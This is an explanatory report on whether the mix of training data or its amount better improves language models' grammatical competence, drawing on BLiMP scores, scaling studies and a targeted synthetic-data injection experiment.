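# Does the mix of training data matter more than its amount? The evidence from grammar in language models

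## What grammatical competence is and how models are tested for it

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. The models behind today's chatbots learn grammar from their training text, without anyone programming in the rules of English, and the sentences they produce mostly follow those rules. They usually match verbs to their subjects correctly, but on some rarer patterns they do worse than random guessing, even after training on trillions of words.

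Researchers disagree about why language models fail on some grammatical patterns. One explanation is that models need more text. In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) suggest instead that the composition of the training data may matter more than its scale. They replaced one percent of a small model's training text with passages containing a pattern on which the model failed, and this raised the score for eight of nine such patterns. How far their suggestion holds depends on what the terms mean and what the scores measure.

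### How a model learns from text

Training begins with a neural network whose parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, have arbitrary values. The network reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. Repeating this over a large body of text, or corpus, is called pretraining, and one full pass over the corpus is an epoch. Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model for particular jobs, but the grammar tests in this dispute don't require fine-tuning.

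### Formal and functional competence

In this report, grammar means formal linguistic competence, which Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) define in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* as knowledge of a language's rules and statistical regularities. Part of it concerns single words (*blick* could be an English word, *bnick* could not), but most of the research is about how words combine. For example, in "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep", the verb agrees with "dogs", although the singular "bedroom" is closer to it. Formal competence also includes knowledge of small, idiosyncratic patterns, such as the one that allows "a beautiful five days in New York" even though English forbids "a days". Linguists call any recurring grammatical pattern a construction.

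Functional competence is the ability to use language to get something done in the world, and it draws on reasoning, factual knowledge and a sense of what other people think. A model can handle the grammar of a sentence but fail to reason from it. For example, models of the early 2020s handled the form of "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" well, but often could not infer from it that improving the syntax improves the semantics.

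Mahowald and colleagues took the distinction between formal and functional competence from neuroscience. A network of areas in the human brain responds to sentences but not to arithmetic, logic or music, and some people who have lost nearly all their language to a stroke can still play chess. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) examines whether language models also use separate internal mechanisms for the two. The grammar tests use only a model's output, so they do not depend on the answer.

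Mahowald and colleagues count the way word meanings combine into sentence meanings as part of formal competence, and general knowledge of the world as part of functional competence. Several constructions that models handle poorly depend on the meaning of "only" or "each", but they still belong to formal competence. Evidence about what improves models' performance on these constructions does not automatically apply to reasoning or factual knowledge.

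### Scale and composition

Data scale is the number of words or tokens in the training text, counting each passage once even if the model trains on it many times. Data composition is what the text contains at a given scale: which constructions occur and how often, what kinds of writing or speech they occur in, and how many sources the text comes from.

Two corpora of 100 million words, one from web pages and one from film subtitles, have the same scale but different compositions, because dialogue is full of short sentences and questions, while web pages are full of news, advertising and explanation. *BabyBERTa* (Huebner, Sulem and colleagues, 2021) measured a similar difference between American adults' speech to young children and Wikipedia. Questions make up 42% of the sentences in the speech corpus and almost none in the Wikipedia sample, and the average sentence has 6.4 words in the speech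 corpus and 24.8 in the Wikipedia sample. Replacing a million words of the web corpus with a million words of subtitles changes its composition but not its scale. Adding another 100 million words from the same web source doubles the scale and keeps the proportions roughly the same, though every construction then appears about twice as often.

Real corpora are usually mixtures. *Call for Papers* (Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues, 2023) presents a corpus of 98 million words assembled for the BabyLM challenge, a yearly contest for models with small training sets. The corpus includes film subtitles (31%), Simple English Wikipedia (15%), ordinary Wikipedia (10%) and speech to children (5%).

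Data scale is separate from model size (the number of parameters) and from the number of epochs (passes over the data). Renduchintala and Bhatia's model has 124 million parameters and trains for 20 epochs on 100 million tokens. It processes two billion tokens in total, but its data scale is 100 million tokens. The BabyLM organisers limit the number of words in the training data but not the number of epochs.

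Whether two corpora contain the same amount of text depends on the unit. Huebner and colleagues counted about 1.15 tokens per word in speech to children and 1.28 in Wikipedia, so equal word counts give unequal token counts. They also could not match their corpora on both words and sentences, so they trained each model for the same number of steps, with a fixed number of sentences per step. As a result, the model trained on Wikipedia processed far more words than the one trained on speech to children.

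### Scoring a minimal pair

A sentence's probability is a poor guide to its grammaticality, because length and rare words also lower the probability. Researchers therefore compare two sentences that differ in one respect, which makes one acceptable and the other not. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". The two sentences have nearly the same length and vocabulary, so a difference in probability should come from the grammar.

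Causal models, such as OpenAI's GPT-2, predict each token from the tokens before it. For them the calculation is a sum of logarithms:

log P(sentence) = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2 | token 1) + log p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) + …

The vertical bar means "given". The model passes if the acceptable sentence gets the higher total, which for negative numbers means the one nearer zero. With invented probabilities, and natural logarithms in brackets, the example works out like this:

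| Token | "The cats annoy Tim" | "The cats annoys Tim" |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 (−3.00) | 0.05 (−3.00) |
| cats | 0.001 (−6.91) | 0.001 (−6.91) |
| annoy / annoys | 0.002 (−6.21) | 0.0001 (−9.21) |
| Tim | 0.001 (−6.91) | 0.002 (−6.21) |
| Total | −23.03 | −25.33 |

The model passes because −23.03 is higher than −25.33. The verb makes the acceptable sentence 20 times as probable as the other one, but "Tim" halves that advantage to 10. If the verb's advantage had been between 1 and 2, the model would have failed the pair despite giving the correct verb form the higher probability.

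Warstadt and colleagues also compared probabilities at the critical word alone. Transformer-XL, one of their models, did much better on several kinds of agreement with this method than with whole-sentence scoring. Averaged over many constructions, the methods gave similar results, so whole-sentence scoring became the norm.

Masked models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, learn to predict a hidden token from the text on both sides of it, so they don't produce left-to-right log probabilities that can be summed to score a sentence. *Masked Language Model Scoring* (Salazar, Liang and colleagues, 2019) instead copies the sentence once for each token, hides a different token in each copy, and sums the log probabilities that the model gives to the hidden tokens. The result is a pseudo-log-likelihood, which is not the log probability of the sentence. For the phrase "San Francisco", GPT-2 gives −7.749 to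 "San", which it predicts without any preceding words, and −0.944 to "Francisco", a total of −8.693. RoBERTa can see "Francisco" when it predicts "San", and its total is −1.006. The difference between these totals is not evidence about grammar, but researchers can compare how often each model ranks the acceptable sentence above the unacceptable one.

Seeing the words on both sides of a verb sometimes helps a model choose the correct form. GPT-2, which sees only the preceding words, ranked "The pamphlets about Winston Churchill has resembled those photographs" above the version with "have", probably because the singular name is next to the verb. BERT, which sees both sides, ranked the pair correctly.

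Words that span several tokens can also be scored too high. If the tokenizer splits "glaciers" into "glac" and "iers", the model sees "iers" while predicting "glac", which makes "glac" easier to guess. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, corrected for this by hiding the later pieces of the word along with the target. They found that the choice of scoring method changes results even on minimal pairs.

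### BLiMP and Zorro

Most of the evidence in this dispute comes from BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which Warstadt and colleagues built for English. It contains 67 sets of 1,000 pairs. The sets, called paradigms, fall under 12 grammatical phenomena. Linguists wrote a template for each paradigm, and a script filled it with words from a list of more than 3,000. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) points out that this procedure often yields implausible sentences. A model's score is the percentage of pairs it ranks correctly, and guessing gives 50%.

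Each of BLiMP's 67 paradigms counts equally toward the overall score, so a model could go from 0% to 100% on one of them and gain only 1.5 points. A model can therefore score well overall while failing completely on a particular construction. The failures are also concentrated in certain areas of grammar. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 studies and found median BLiMP scores above 85% for every kind of agreement, and below 75% for reflexives, words like "ever", quantifiers and islands.

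Many of the words in BLiMP never occur in what adults say to toddlers, so it is a hard test for a model trained only on such speech. Huebner and colleagues therefore made Zorro, which has 23 paradigms of 2,000 pairs each, covering 13 phenomena. Eleven of these come from BLiMP, and the two additions are pronoun case and a "local attractor" paradigm, in which the wrong sentence looks grammatical if read a few words at a time ("can the husband changes?"). All the test words belong to the small vocabulary of BabyBERTa, the masked model they were studying, and their total frequency is about the same in speech to children, simplified news and Wikipedia.

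Zorro is also the easier test, because Huebner and colleagues left out paradigms on which earlier models had done badly. BabyBERTa scored about 78% on Zorro and 61.6% on BLiMP after learning from the same speech to children, so a score on one test is a poor guide to the score on the other. Results also depend on the scoring method. RoBERTa got 82.5% on Zorro when the researchers gave it whole sentences with nothing hidden, and 90.2% when they hid each token in turn. The Zorro code repository now holds a later version of the test sentences, with capitalised names and different word combinations.

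### The grammar behind the hard pairs

Reflexives are words such as "herself" and "themselves" that take their reference from another phrase, the antecedent. Principle A of Noam Chomsky's binding theory requires the antecedent to be in roughly the same clause as the reflexive. "Carlos said that Lori helped him" is grammatical, but "Carlos said that Lori helped himself" is not, because Carlos is in the outer clause.

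The antecedent must also c-command the reflexive. Sentences consist of phrases nested inside phrases, and a phrase c-commands everything inside the phrase it directly combines with. In "A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves", the whole subject, from "a lot" to "Alice", combines with "healed themselves" and so c-commands the reflexive. "Alice" combines only with "about", so it does not c-command the reflexive, and replacing "themselves" with "herself" would be ungrammatical. A model that matched reflexives to the closest name would fail this pair. Another paradigm, called reconstruction, moves the reflexive to the front and contrasts "It's herself who Karen criticized" with the ungrammatical "It's herself who criticized Karen". The first is grammatical because English treats "herself" as though it still followed "criticized".

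Negative polarity items, such as "ever" and "any", need a licensing word or structure, such as a negation, a question or the word "only". "Only Bill would ever complain" is acceptable, but "Even Bill would ever complain" is not. The licensing word must also c-command the item. "Only those doctors who Karla respects ever conceal many snakes" is acceptable. "Those doctors who only Karla respects ever conceal many snakes" has the same words but is unacceptable, because "only" is inside the relative clause and does not c-command "ever". A model that just checked whether "only" appeared earlier in the sentence could not tell the two apart.

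English questions often move a phrase from its usual position. In "Which bikes is John fixing?" the bikes are the object of "fixing", and linguists call the empty position after the verb a gap. Islands are parts of a sentence where such a gap cannot normally occur. A clause that begins with "before" is an island, so "Who has Colleen aggravated before kissing Judy?" is acceptable and "Who has Colleen aggravated Judy before kissing?" is not. Half of a coordination is also an island, so "Who will Elizabeth and Gregory cure?" is acceptable and "Who will Elizabeth cure and Gregory?" is not. English also doesn't allow a question word to move without the noun that follows it, so "David would cure what snake?" is acceptable and "What would David cure snake?" is not. Related paradigms test whether a gap has a question word to fill it, so "Nina has learned who most men sound like" is acceptable and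 "Nina has learned that most men sound like" is not.

Sentences that open with "there is" or "there are" accept some quantifiers and reject others. "There aren't many lights darkening" is acceptable, but "There aren't all lights darkening" is not. "Each", "every" and "most" behave like "all". A second paradigm tests the same restriction by pairing the unacceptable "There is each book disturbing Margaret" with the acceptable "Each book is there disturbing Margaret", where the quantifier comes before "there".

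### Scores below 50%

A model with no information about a construction would guess, and on 1,000 independent pairs guessing almost always scores within a few points of 50%. A score of 49% is therefore indistinguishable from guessing. A score of 20% shows a systematic preference for the wrong sentence, so the model must have learned some regularity elsewhere that conflicts with the rule.

A model can do well on one test of a grammatical rule and badly on another. Two paradigms with "there" test the same rule about quantifiers, but GPT-2 scored very differently on them in Warstadt and colleagues' results. It ranked 99% of pairs correctly when the acceptable sentences were like "There aren't many lights darkening", and 24% when they were like "Each book is there disturbing Margaret". The second kind of sentence is unusual even though it is acceptable, and that may be enough to explain the low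 score.

The lowest scores came from the pair "Should Monica ever grin?" and "Monica should ever grin", on which three of their four models scored 1% or 2%. Two of the three had learned from Wikipedia and one from news text. Questions are almost absent from Wikipedia, so a plausible explanation is that an opening "Should" lowers a sentence's probability so much that nothing later can make up for it. GPT-2, which had learned from web pages, scored 67%. This comparison cannot separate the effect of the kind of text from the effect of the amount, because GPT-2 had also learned from roughly a hundred times as much text as the two Wikipedia models.

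Whether the mix of training data matters more than its amount can be a question about what limits today's models. If a model trained on trillions of tokens still ranks "There is each book disturbing Margaret" above the grammatical alternative, the question is whether more text of the same kind would correct the error or only different text would. It can also be a question about which change improves grammar more for the same cost. A developer with the money for one more training run could spend it on more tokens or on better-chosen ones.

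The answers can differ, because a few thousand sentences of the right kind might fix a failure on one paradigm that no affordable amount of web text would fix, but do little for the other 66, while an increase in scale slightly improves many of them. The question about cost also can't be answered until someone chooses a unit, since a million tokens written to order and a million copied from the web are the same amount of data at very different prices.

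## Scale: what more text and larger models add to grammar

The idea that more text does little for grammar predates today's large models. In *Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models*, van Schijndel, Mueller and Linzen (2019) trained 125 LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text word by word and keeps a running memory of it. They combined five network sizes with five amounts of Wikipedia text (2, 10, 20, 40 and 80 million words), drawing five samples for each amount. They tested the models on agreement, with pairs such as "The author next to the guards has books" and the same sentence with "have".

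Increasing the training text from 2 to 10 million words clearly raised the average score. Doubling it to 20 million words made no difference, doubling it again helped, and the last doubling did not. Larger networks did better up to 400 units per layer, but not beyond. Accuracy also varied widely between constructions. Ten million words were enough for over 99% accuracy when the verb stood next to its subject. In sentences like "The movies the security guard has are good", where no "that" marks the start of the relative clause, accuracy levelled off at about 70%. Accuracy on reflexives after a relative clause ("The manager that the architects like doubted himself") stayed between 61% and 76% at every size of network and corpus.

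Van Schijndel and colleagues also estimated how much text an LSTM would need to match people. They assumed that every doubling of the text removes the same fraction of the remaining errors:

error after n doublings = starting error × (1 − r)ⁿ

Here r is the fraction of errors removed by one doubling of the training text. In an invented example, a model has a 30% error rate after 40 million words, and each doubling removes a tenth of its errors. It would need about 17 doublings, or roughly 5 trillion words, to reach 5%. Using the fraction they had measured between 20 and 40 million words, the researchers estimated that the models would need over 10 billion tokens to reach human accuracy on each construction they had not yet mastered, and trillions to reach 99.99% on most of them. They called such amounts impractical, but by 2024 developers were training on trillions of tokens.

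The estimate is fragile because it rests on one doubling, and it applied only to LSTMs. The comparison with transformers, the network design behind GPT-2 and today's chatbots, was rough. The transformer scores came from another study with a different scoring method, and BERT saw only the words before the verb. GPT had learned from 1 billion words and BERT from 3.3 billion, yet they did no better than the LSTMs in seven of ten agreement tests. But Yoav Goldberg had reported much better results when BERT could see the whole sentence.

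Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, compared the effect of more text with the effect of a different network design. They trained four designs on 1, 5, 14 and 42 million tokens of newspaper text: an LSTM, an LSTM with a built-in bias towards nested structure, a network that learns sentences together with their parse trees, and GPT-2. Their 34 test suites compared the probability of critical words in several versions of a sentence. A model usually had to get several comparisons right to pass an item, so guessing would score about 25%.

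Both model design and the amount of text affected the scores, but design explained more of the variation. The network with parse trees matched a word-by-word model trained on about 100 times as much text. GPT-2 models trained on 14 or 42 million tokens scored about as well as OpenAI's own GPT-2, which was trained on more than 100 times as much text.

This last result is weaker than it looks. Hu and colleagues' GPT-2 models used OpenAI's token vocabulary, which came from the larger corpus, and their scores fell sharply when the researchers switched to whole words. OpenAI's models also did best on every group of tests, including the one with reflexives and "ever", where most other models did poorly. And comparing corpora of 1 and 42 million tokens gives little evidence about the effect of billions.

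### How many words grammar needs

*When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) covered a wider range of corpus sizes and gave a clearer curve. It tested twelve versions of the masked model RoBERTa, three each trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words of Wikipedia and self-published books, along with the original RoBERTa, trained on about 30 billion words. The table gives BLiMP scores in percent, averaged over the three models at each size up to 1 billion words. The last column shows how often individual people choose the sentence that BLiMP marks as acceptable.

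| Phenomenon | 1M words | 10M | 100M | 1B | About 30B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of BLiMP | 58.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 81.8 | 85.4 | 88.6 |
| Determiner–noun agreement | 60.6 | 90.7 | 94.4 | 95.7 | 97.0 | 92.2 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 53.2 | 77.5 | 84.2 | 89.5 | 91.9 | 90.9 |
| Binding | 57.9 | 72.3 | 74.7 | 78.0 | 77.8 | 87.3 |
| Islands | 49.3 | 50.6 | 62.0 | 66.5 | 80.7 | 84.9 |
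| Quantifiers | 65.8 | 61.3 | 62.4 | 67.0 | 69.8 | 86.6 |

The first tenfold increase in text adds 13 points to the overall score, the second 6 and the third 3. The gain from 1 billion to 30 billion words is 3.6 points, or about 2.5 per tenfold increase. A baseline model from the BabyLM challenge also improved sharply at small scale, scoring 63% on BLiMP after 10 million words and 75% after 100 million.

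The overall score combines grammatical phenomena that improve at different rates. Models have nearly mastered determiner–noun agreement ("that chair", not "that chairs") by 10 million words, and Zhang and colleagues point out that agreement is very frequent and mostly local. Scores on islands stay at chance until 10 million words and rise 14 points between 1 billion and 30 billion, so the billions of extra words clearly matter there. However, the original RoBERTa also learned from news and web pages, so its lead on islands could come partly from the kind of text. Scores on quantifiers barely improve at any size.

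Zhang and colleagues also froze each network and trained a small classifier on its internal activations to recover features such as parts of speech. On their fitted curve for syntactic features, about 10 million words brought 90% of the possible improvement. Learning world knowledge took far more text. On a test that requires common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, scores rose clearly only between 1 billion and 30 billion words. The researchers also fine-tuned the models for tasks that involved answering questions about passages and judging causes and effects. On most of these tasks, scores improved fastest after 1 billion words and were still rising at 30 billion.

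Some of this apparent need for more words may be a need for more training. Colin Raffel and colleagues found that, on similar tasks, models trained on about 500 million words could match models trained on 34 billion. They kept the total number of tokens processed the same, so the models with less text went through it many more times. Zhang and colleagues instead ended training when a model stopped improving on held-out text.

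### From a hundred million tokens to fifteen trillion

Those experiments stopped at 30 billion words. Renduchintala and Bhatia extended the comparison to trillions of tokens with a table of six models. They trained the two GPT-2 models themselves on random samples of FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. SmolLM2 is a family of small models from Hugging Face, and Llama 3 is a family from Meta. All scores are percentages.

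| Model | Parameters | Tokens, as listed | All of BLiMP | "Only" and "ever" | Reconstruction | "There" and quantifiers | Subject island |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124M | 100 million | 74.77 | 20.9 | 37.2 | 23.4 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 | 124M | 10 billion | 80.13 | 57.8 | 36.2 | 23.2 | 44.5 |
| SmolLM2 | 135M | 15 trillion | 80 | 44 | 33.7 | 33.5 | 45.4 |
| SmolLM2 | 1.7B | 15 trillion | 81.51 | 63.2 | 53.6 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
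| Llama 3 | 8B | over 15 trillion | 83.39 | 61.3 | 55 | 62.3 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3 | 70B | over 15 trillion | 84.16 | 63.8 | 49.6 | 57.6 | 49.9 |

The first two rows are the only clean test of data scale, because they share the same network and source of text. A hundred times as much text raised the overall score by 5.36 points, or about 2.7 per tenfold increase. Even here, the amount of training is uncertain. The smaller run made 20 passes over its text, processing 2 billion tokens in total. If the larger run made a single pass, it processed only five times as many.

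*SmolLM2* (Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, was trained on about 11 trillion tokens in roughly two passes over the data. Its data scale is therefore between 5 and 6 trillion tokens, so the figure of 15 trillion is wrong for at least this model. That figure is the size of the whole FineWeb collection, which is probably where it came from. Most of the training text came from two filtered collections of web pages rather than plain FineWeb. One of the two was selected for educational content, and the developers added mathematics, computer code and examples of instructions being followed.

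According to *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025), the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) puts the mix at about half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in languages other than English. So the model was trained on perhaps 7 or 8 trillion tokens of ordinary prose. From GPT-2 to Llama 3, the amount of text, the kind of text and the size of the network all change at once.

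Even with these corrections, the curve flattens. The smaller SmolLM2 model is about the size of GPT-2 and scores the same as GPT-2 did after 10 billion tokens. Whatever the exact count, SmolLM2 was trained on trillions of tokens, so hundreds of times more text brought no gain. Llama 3 8B scores 3.3 points more than the better GPT-2 model. If all of that came from having about 1,500 times as much text, the gain would be about one point per tenfold increase, but Llama 3 8B also has 65 times as many parameters. Llama 3 70B has about nine times as many parameters as the 8B model and scores only 0.8 points higher.

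However, the gains flatten partly because scores are approaching the rate at which people agree with BLiMP's labels, which is 88.6%. A model at 80% therefore has much less room to improve than one at 60%. The better GPT-2 model closed 39% of the gap between the weaker one and people, and Llama 3 70B then closed 48% of the remaining gap. Measured this way, progress continued, but the second step took 1,500 times the text and more than 500 times the parameters.

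The differences between the largest models are also close to the measurement error. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez, 2025) reports BLiMP scores of 79.1% and 80.2% for the same two SmolLM2 models, where Renduchintala and Bhatia got 80% and 81.5%. Two evaluations of one model can therefore differ by more than the 0.8 points that separate Llama 3 8B from Llama 3 70B.

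### Constructions that more text leaves behind

After training on 100 million tokens, GPT-2 scored above 90% on 19 of BLiMP's 67 paradigms. Perfect scores on those 19 would raise its average by only 1.3 points. It scored below 50% on nine others, where perfect scores would add 8.7 points. Whether more text or a larger model can raise the average much further therefore depends heavily on how much it helps with a few difficult constructions.

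The last four columns of the table show the results for four of the nine paradigms. Three are familiar: the position of "only" before "ever", the fronted reflexive in "It's herself who Karen criticized", and sentences like "Each book is there disturbing Margaret". The fourth, the subject island paradigm, tests whether a question word can come from inside a subject that contains a verb: "Who did Anna's helping Tom surprise?" is acceptable, but "Who did Anna's helping surprise Tom?" is not.

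Renduchintala and Bhatia conclude that scale does not reliably fix these failures. None of the six models in the table scores above 64% on any of the four, so the conclusion holds for these models, the newest of which date from early 2025. Scale can still help. On "only" and "ever", GPT-2 rose from 20.9% to 57.8% with a hundred times more text of the same kind, one of the largest effects of scale in any of these studies. On the paradigm with "there", Llama 3 8B scored 62.3%, against 23.2% for the better GPT-2 model. More text alone probably did not produce that gain, because the small SmolLM2 model reached only 33.5%.

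The other two paradigms, reconstruction and the subject island, support the pessimistic reading better. Llama 3 70B scored 49.6% and 49.9% on them, about what guessing would give. The 8-billion-parameter version, about a ninth the size, did better on both and also on "there".

The reconstruction results also show why comparing only finished models can mislead. The two GPT-2 runs ended with similar scores, 37.2% and 36.2%. But Renduchintala and Bhatia also tested the model on every paradigm as it trained on the 10 billion tokens. Its reconstruction score rose early in training and then gradually fell. With more text from the same source, the model lost much of its early preference for the right sentences. Renduchintala and Bhatia do not explain the fall, but one possibility is interference, in which updates from frequent sentences undo what the model learned from rare ones.

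Most of the 67 curves had other shapes. Scores rose quickly to near-perfect on some paradigms and slowly on others, and on a few, like the one with "there", they stayed below chance. For those few, the 10 billion tokens contained either too little evidence for the right preference or more evidence for the wrong one.

### Pooling the published scores

A single study usually covers only a few models. Graichen and colleagues pooled 134 average BLiMP scores from the studies in their review and fitted a regression to predict the scores from the number of training tokens and whether the model was causal or masked. They gave each study and each model its own baseline so that one study with unusually high scores would not distort the result.

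Both predictors were statistically significant. Causal models scored about 9 points lower than masked models for the same amount of training text. Graichen and colleagues suspect that learning to predict words from the context on both sides produces better representations of sentences. The two kinds of model also need different scoring methods, which may account for some of the gap.

The coefficient for the amount of text was 0.002 points per billion tokens, which gives unrealistic predictions if taken literally. An increase from 100 million to 10 billion tokens should add about 0.02 points, but GPT-2 gained 5.36. An increase to 15 trillion tokens should add about 30 points, which would put a causal model at about 98%, but Llama 3 scored 83% to 84%. The regression assumes that every extra billion tokens adds the same number of points, whereas Graichen and colleagues' plot shows scores rising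 roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the token count. The coefficient is good evidence that more text goes with higher scores, but not of how much higher.

It also can't separate the effect of more text from that of larger models, because it didn't include the number of parameters as a predictor, and larger models usually train on more text. The only models the reviewed studies tested above 30 billion tokens and 1 billion parameters were causal, so it is unknown whether masked models would keep their lead at that scale.

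In their review, Graichen and colleagues also ranked the models on each grammatical phenomenon. A model that did well on one phenomenon usually did well on the others. The average correlation between rankings was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings. So whatever makes a model better at grammar tends to help with all the phenomena. Quantifiers were the exception, with only weak to moderate correlations. They were also the phenomenon that hardly improved with more text in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

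### Does a larger network know more grammar?

Collado-Montañez and colleagues tested 23 models with 135 million to 32 billion parameters and reported that what they call linguistic competence rises with model size, but less than half as steeply as memorisation of facts. Their measure is broader than grammar, since it averages BLiMP with a test of word meanings and three tests of whether one sentence follows from or paraphrases another.

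On BLiMP alone, their scores barely change with model size. The eleven smallest models average 80.3% and the eleven largest 80.7%. The smallest, SmolLM2 with 135 million parameters, scores 79.1%, and the best, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 14 billion, scores 83.2%. Most of the rise in their measure comes from the tests of sentence meaning, where the smallest model scores 41% and the largest 81%.

Scores differed more between developers than between model sizes. Two models from the Yi family, with 6 and 9 billion parameters, scored about 70%, well below SmolLM2 models a fraction of their size. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 81.8% and the 32-billion-parameter one 82.9%, but the 3-billion-parameter one scored only 72.7%. Collado-Montañez and colleagues do not explain the dips.

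Model size helped more in a test of French. *QFrBLiMP* (Beauchemin, Veilleux and colleagues, 2025) tested 77 open models, with up to about 72 billion parameters, on 1,761 minimal pairs built by hand from a Quebec government guide to correct French. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in parameters. The small models varied widely, while those near 10 billion parameters clustered between 85% and 90%, just below the human score.

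French may show a clearer trend because it makes up a small share of most models' training text, which would put the models on an earlier, steeper part of the curve. Graichen and colleagues' review fits this explanation. In over 1,500 scores covering 113 languages, accuracy rose by about 7 percentage points with each step up a scale that rates languages by how much digital text and how many language tools they have. Still, the 77 models came from many developers and differed in training text as well as size. The guide is also public, so some of the test sentences may have been in that text.

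Larger models also did poorly on one construction in the Quebec test, orphaned prepositions, which are prepositions left without their noun. People chose the right sentence 84% of the time. The Qwen2.5 models scored 43% with 7 billion parameters, 33% with 14 billion and 60% with 72 billion, which was the best result Beauchemin and colleagues highlighted. They report this as a small improvement on guessing, but with only 63 pairs, guessing would often score anywhere from 38% to 62%.

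## Composition as the frequency of constructions

Some constructions stay difficult for models however much ordinary text they are trained on, perhaps because ordinary text hardly contains them. "Each book is there disturbing Margaret" is grammatical, but almost nobody writes sentences like it. If rarity is the problem, adding such sentences to the training text should help even when the total amount of text stays the same. Renduchintala and Bhatia tested this, and the experiment is the main evidence for their suggestion that composition may matter more than scale.

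### Injecting one construction at a time

Renduchintala and Bhatia trained eleven models from scratch, all with the architecture of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. Each model's training consisted of 20 passes through 100 million tokens. The baseline's training data was entirely web pages from FineWeb. For each of the nine paradigms on which the baseline scored below 50%, they trained another model on 99 million tokens of web pages and 1 million tokens of synthetic text aimed at that paradigm, a method called targeted injection. The eleventh model was a control, trained with a million tokens of random synthetic text in place of the targeted text, because machine-written prose differs from web pages in many ways and could change the scores by itself.

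GPT-OSS 120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, wrote the passages. Each prompt gave it a template for the construction, a randomly chosen genre and subgenre, and a list of words to include. For "It's herself who Karen criticized", the template was "It's", then a reflexive, a relative pronoun, a subject and a verb phrase. The 39 genres ranged from legal documents and sports to poetry and customer support. Each passage had to be fluent, read like a real example of its genre, and contain one target sentence without mentioning grammar. The million tokens contained about 3,000 target sentences, or about one per 330 tokens, so most of the synthetic text was ordinary prose.

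The table shows the results as percentages. The last column gives the highest score among the other ten models on the same paradigm.

| Acceptable sentence of the pair | Web text only | Random synthetic text | Targeted text | Best of the other ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those doctors who Karla respects ever conceal many snakes | 20.9 | 17.0 | 69.4 | 45.4 |
| Each book is there disturbing Margaret | 23.4 | 12.6 | 51.8 | 23.4 |
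| Martin did find out what every cashier that shouldn't drink wore | 23.8 | 24.6 | 41.2 | 33.3 |
| Should Monica ever grin? | 30.8 | 25.2 | 44.2 | 38.3 |
| It's herself who Karen criticized | 37.2 | 44.7 | 78.9 | 50.8 |
| Who did Anna's helping Tom surprise? | 40.4 | 31.3 | 52.2 | 49.5 |
| David would cure what snake? | 45.3 | 44.6 | 63.2 | 55.9 |
| What lights could Spain sell and Andrea discover? | 46.5 | 40.7 | 62.4 | 56.2 |
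| A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves | 49.0 | 50.4 | 46.0 | 51.9 |

In the pair about Martin, the unacceptable sentence has "that" in place of "what", which leaves "wore" without an object. In the pair about Spain and Andrea, the unacceptable sentence is "What could Spain sell lights and Andrea discover?", which separates "what" from its noun, "lights".

Targeted text raised the score on eight of the nine paradigms, by 12 to 49 points over the baseline. Four of the eight ended clearly above 50%, two ended at about 52%, which is no better than guessing, and two stayed below 50%. On the last four, the targeted text weakened or removed a preference for the wrong sentence but did not produce a preference for the right one.

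The two best results are close to human accuracy. When Warstadt and colleagues checked BLiMP against human judgements, individual people chose the sentence labelled acceptable 72% of the time on the paradigm with "only" and "ever", and 78% of the time on "It's herself who Karen criticized". The targeted models scored 69.4% and 78.9%. The gap remained wide elsewhere, as on "Should Monica ever grin?", where people scored 98% and the targeted model scored 44.2%.

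### Gains and noise

Renduchintala and Bhatia report one score per model, with no repeated runs from different random starting values, although two networks trained on the same text can score differently. The 1,000 pairs in each paradigm limit the error from the choice of test sentences, but not the variation between training runs.

Their full results partly substitute for repeated runs. All eleven models took the whole test, so each paradigm has scores from ten models trained without text aimed at it. On "only" and "ever", those ten scored between 17.0% and 45.4%. The model that scored 45.4% was trained on passages with sentences like "Each book is there disturbing Margaret", so text aimed at another construction produced half the gain that targeted text did.

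Accuracy changed even more on some paradigms outside the nine. The baseline chose "Only Bill would ever complain" over "Even Bill would ever complain" 55.1% of the time, compared with 66.4% for the control and 97.1% for the model trained on echo questions like "David would cure what snake?" Echo questions have no obvious connection to "only" and "ever".

Swings of this kind are common in this part of grammar. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), a study of models trained on artificial strings before ordinary text, reports a spread for each change in BLiMP score. The spread is about one point for determiner–noun agreement, 4 to 8 points for quantifiers, and 4 to 11 for words like "ever". These figures are for averages over several paradigms, so a single paradigm probably varies more. Three of the nine injected paradigms belong to the two noisier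 groups.

Even so, the overall pattern is almost certainly not due to chance. On all eight paradigms that improved, the model with the targeted text beat all ten others. If the targeted text had no effect, the matching model would come first about one time in eleven on each paradigm, and the odds against it coming first on eight out of nine would be millions to one.

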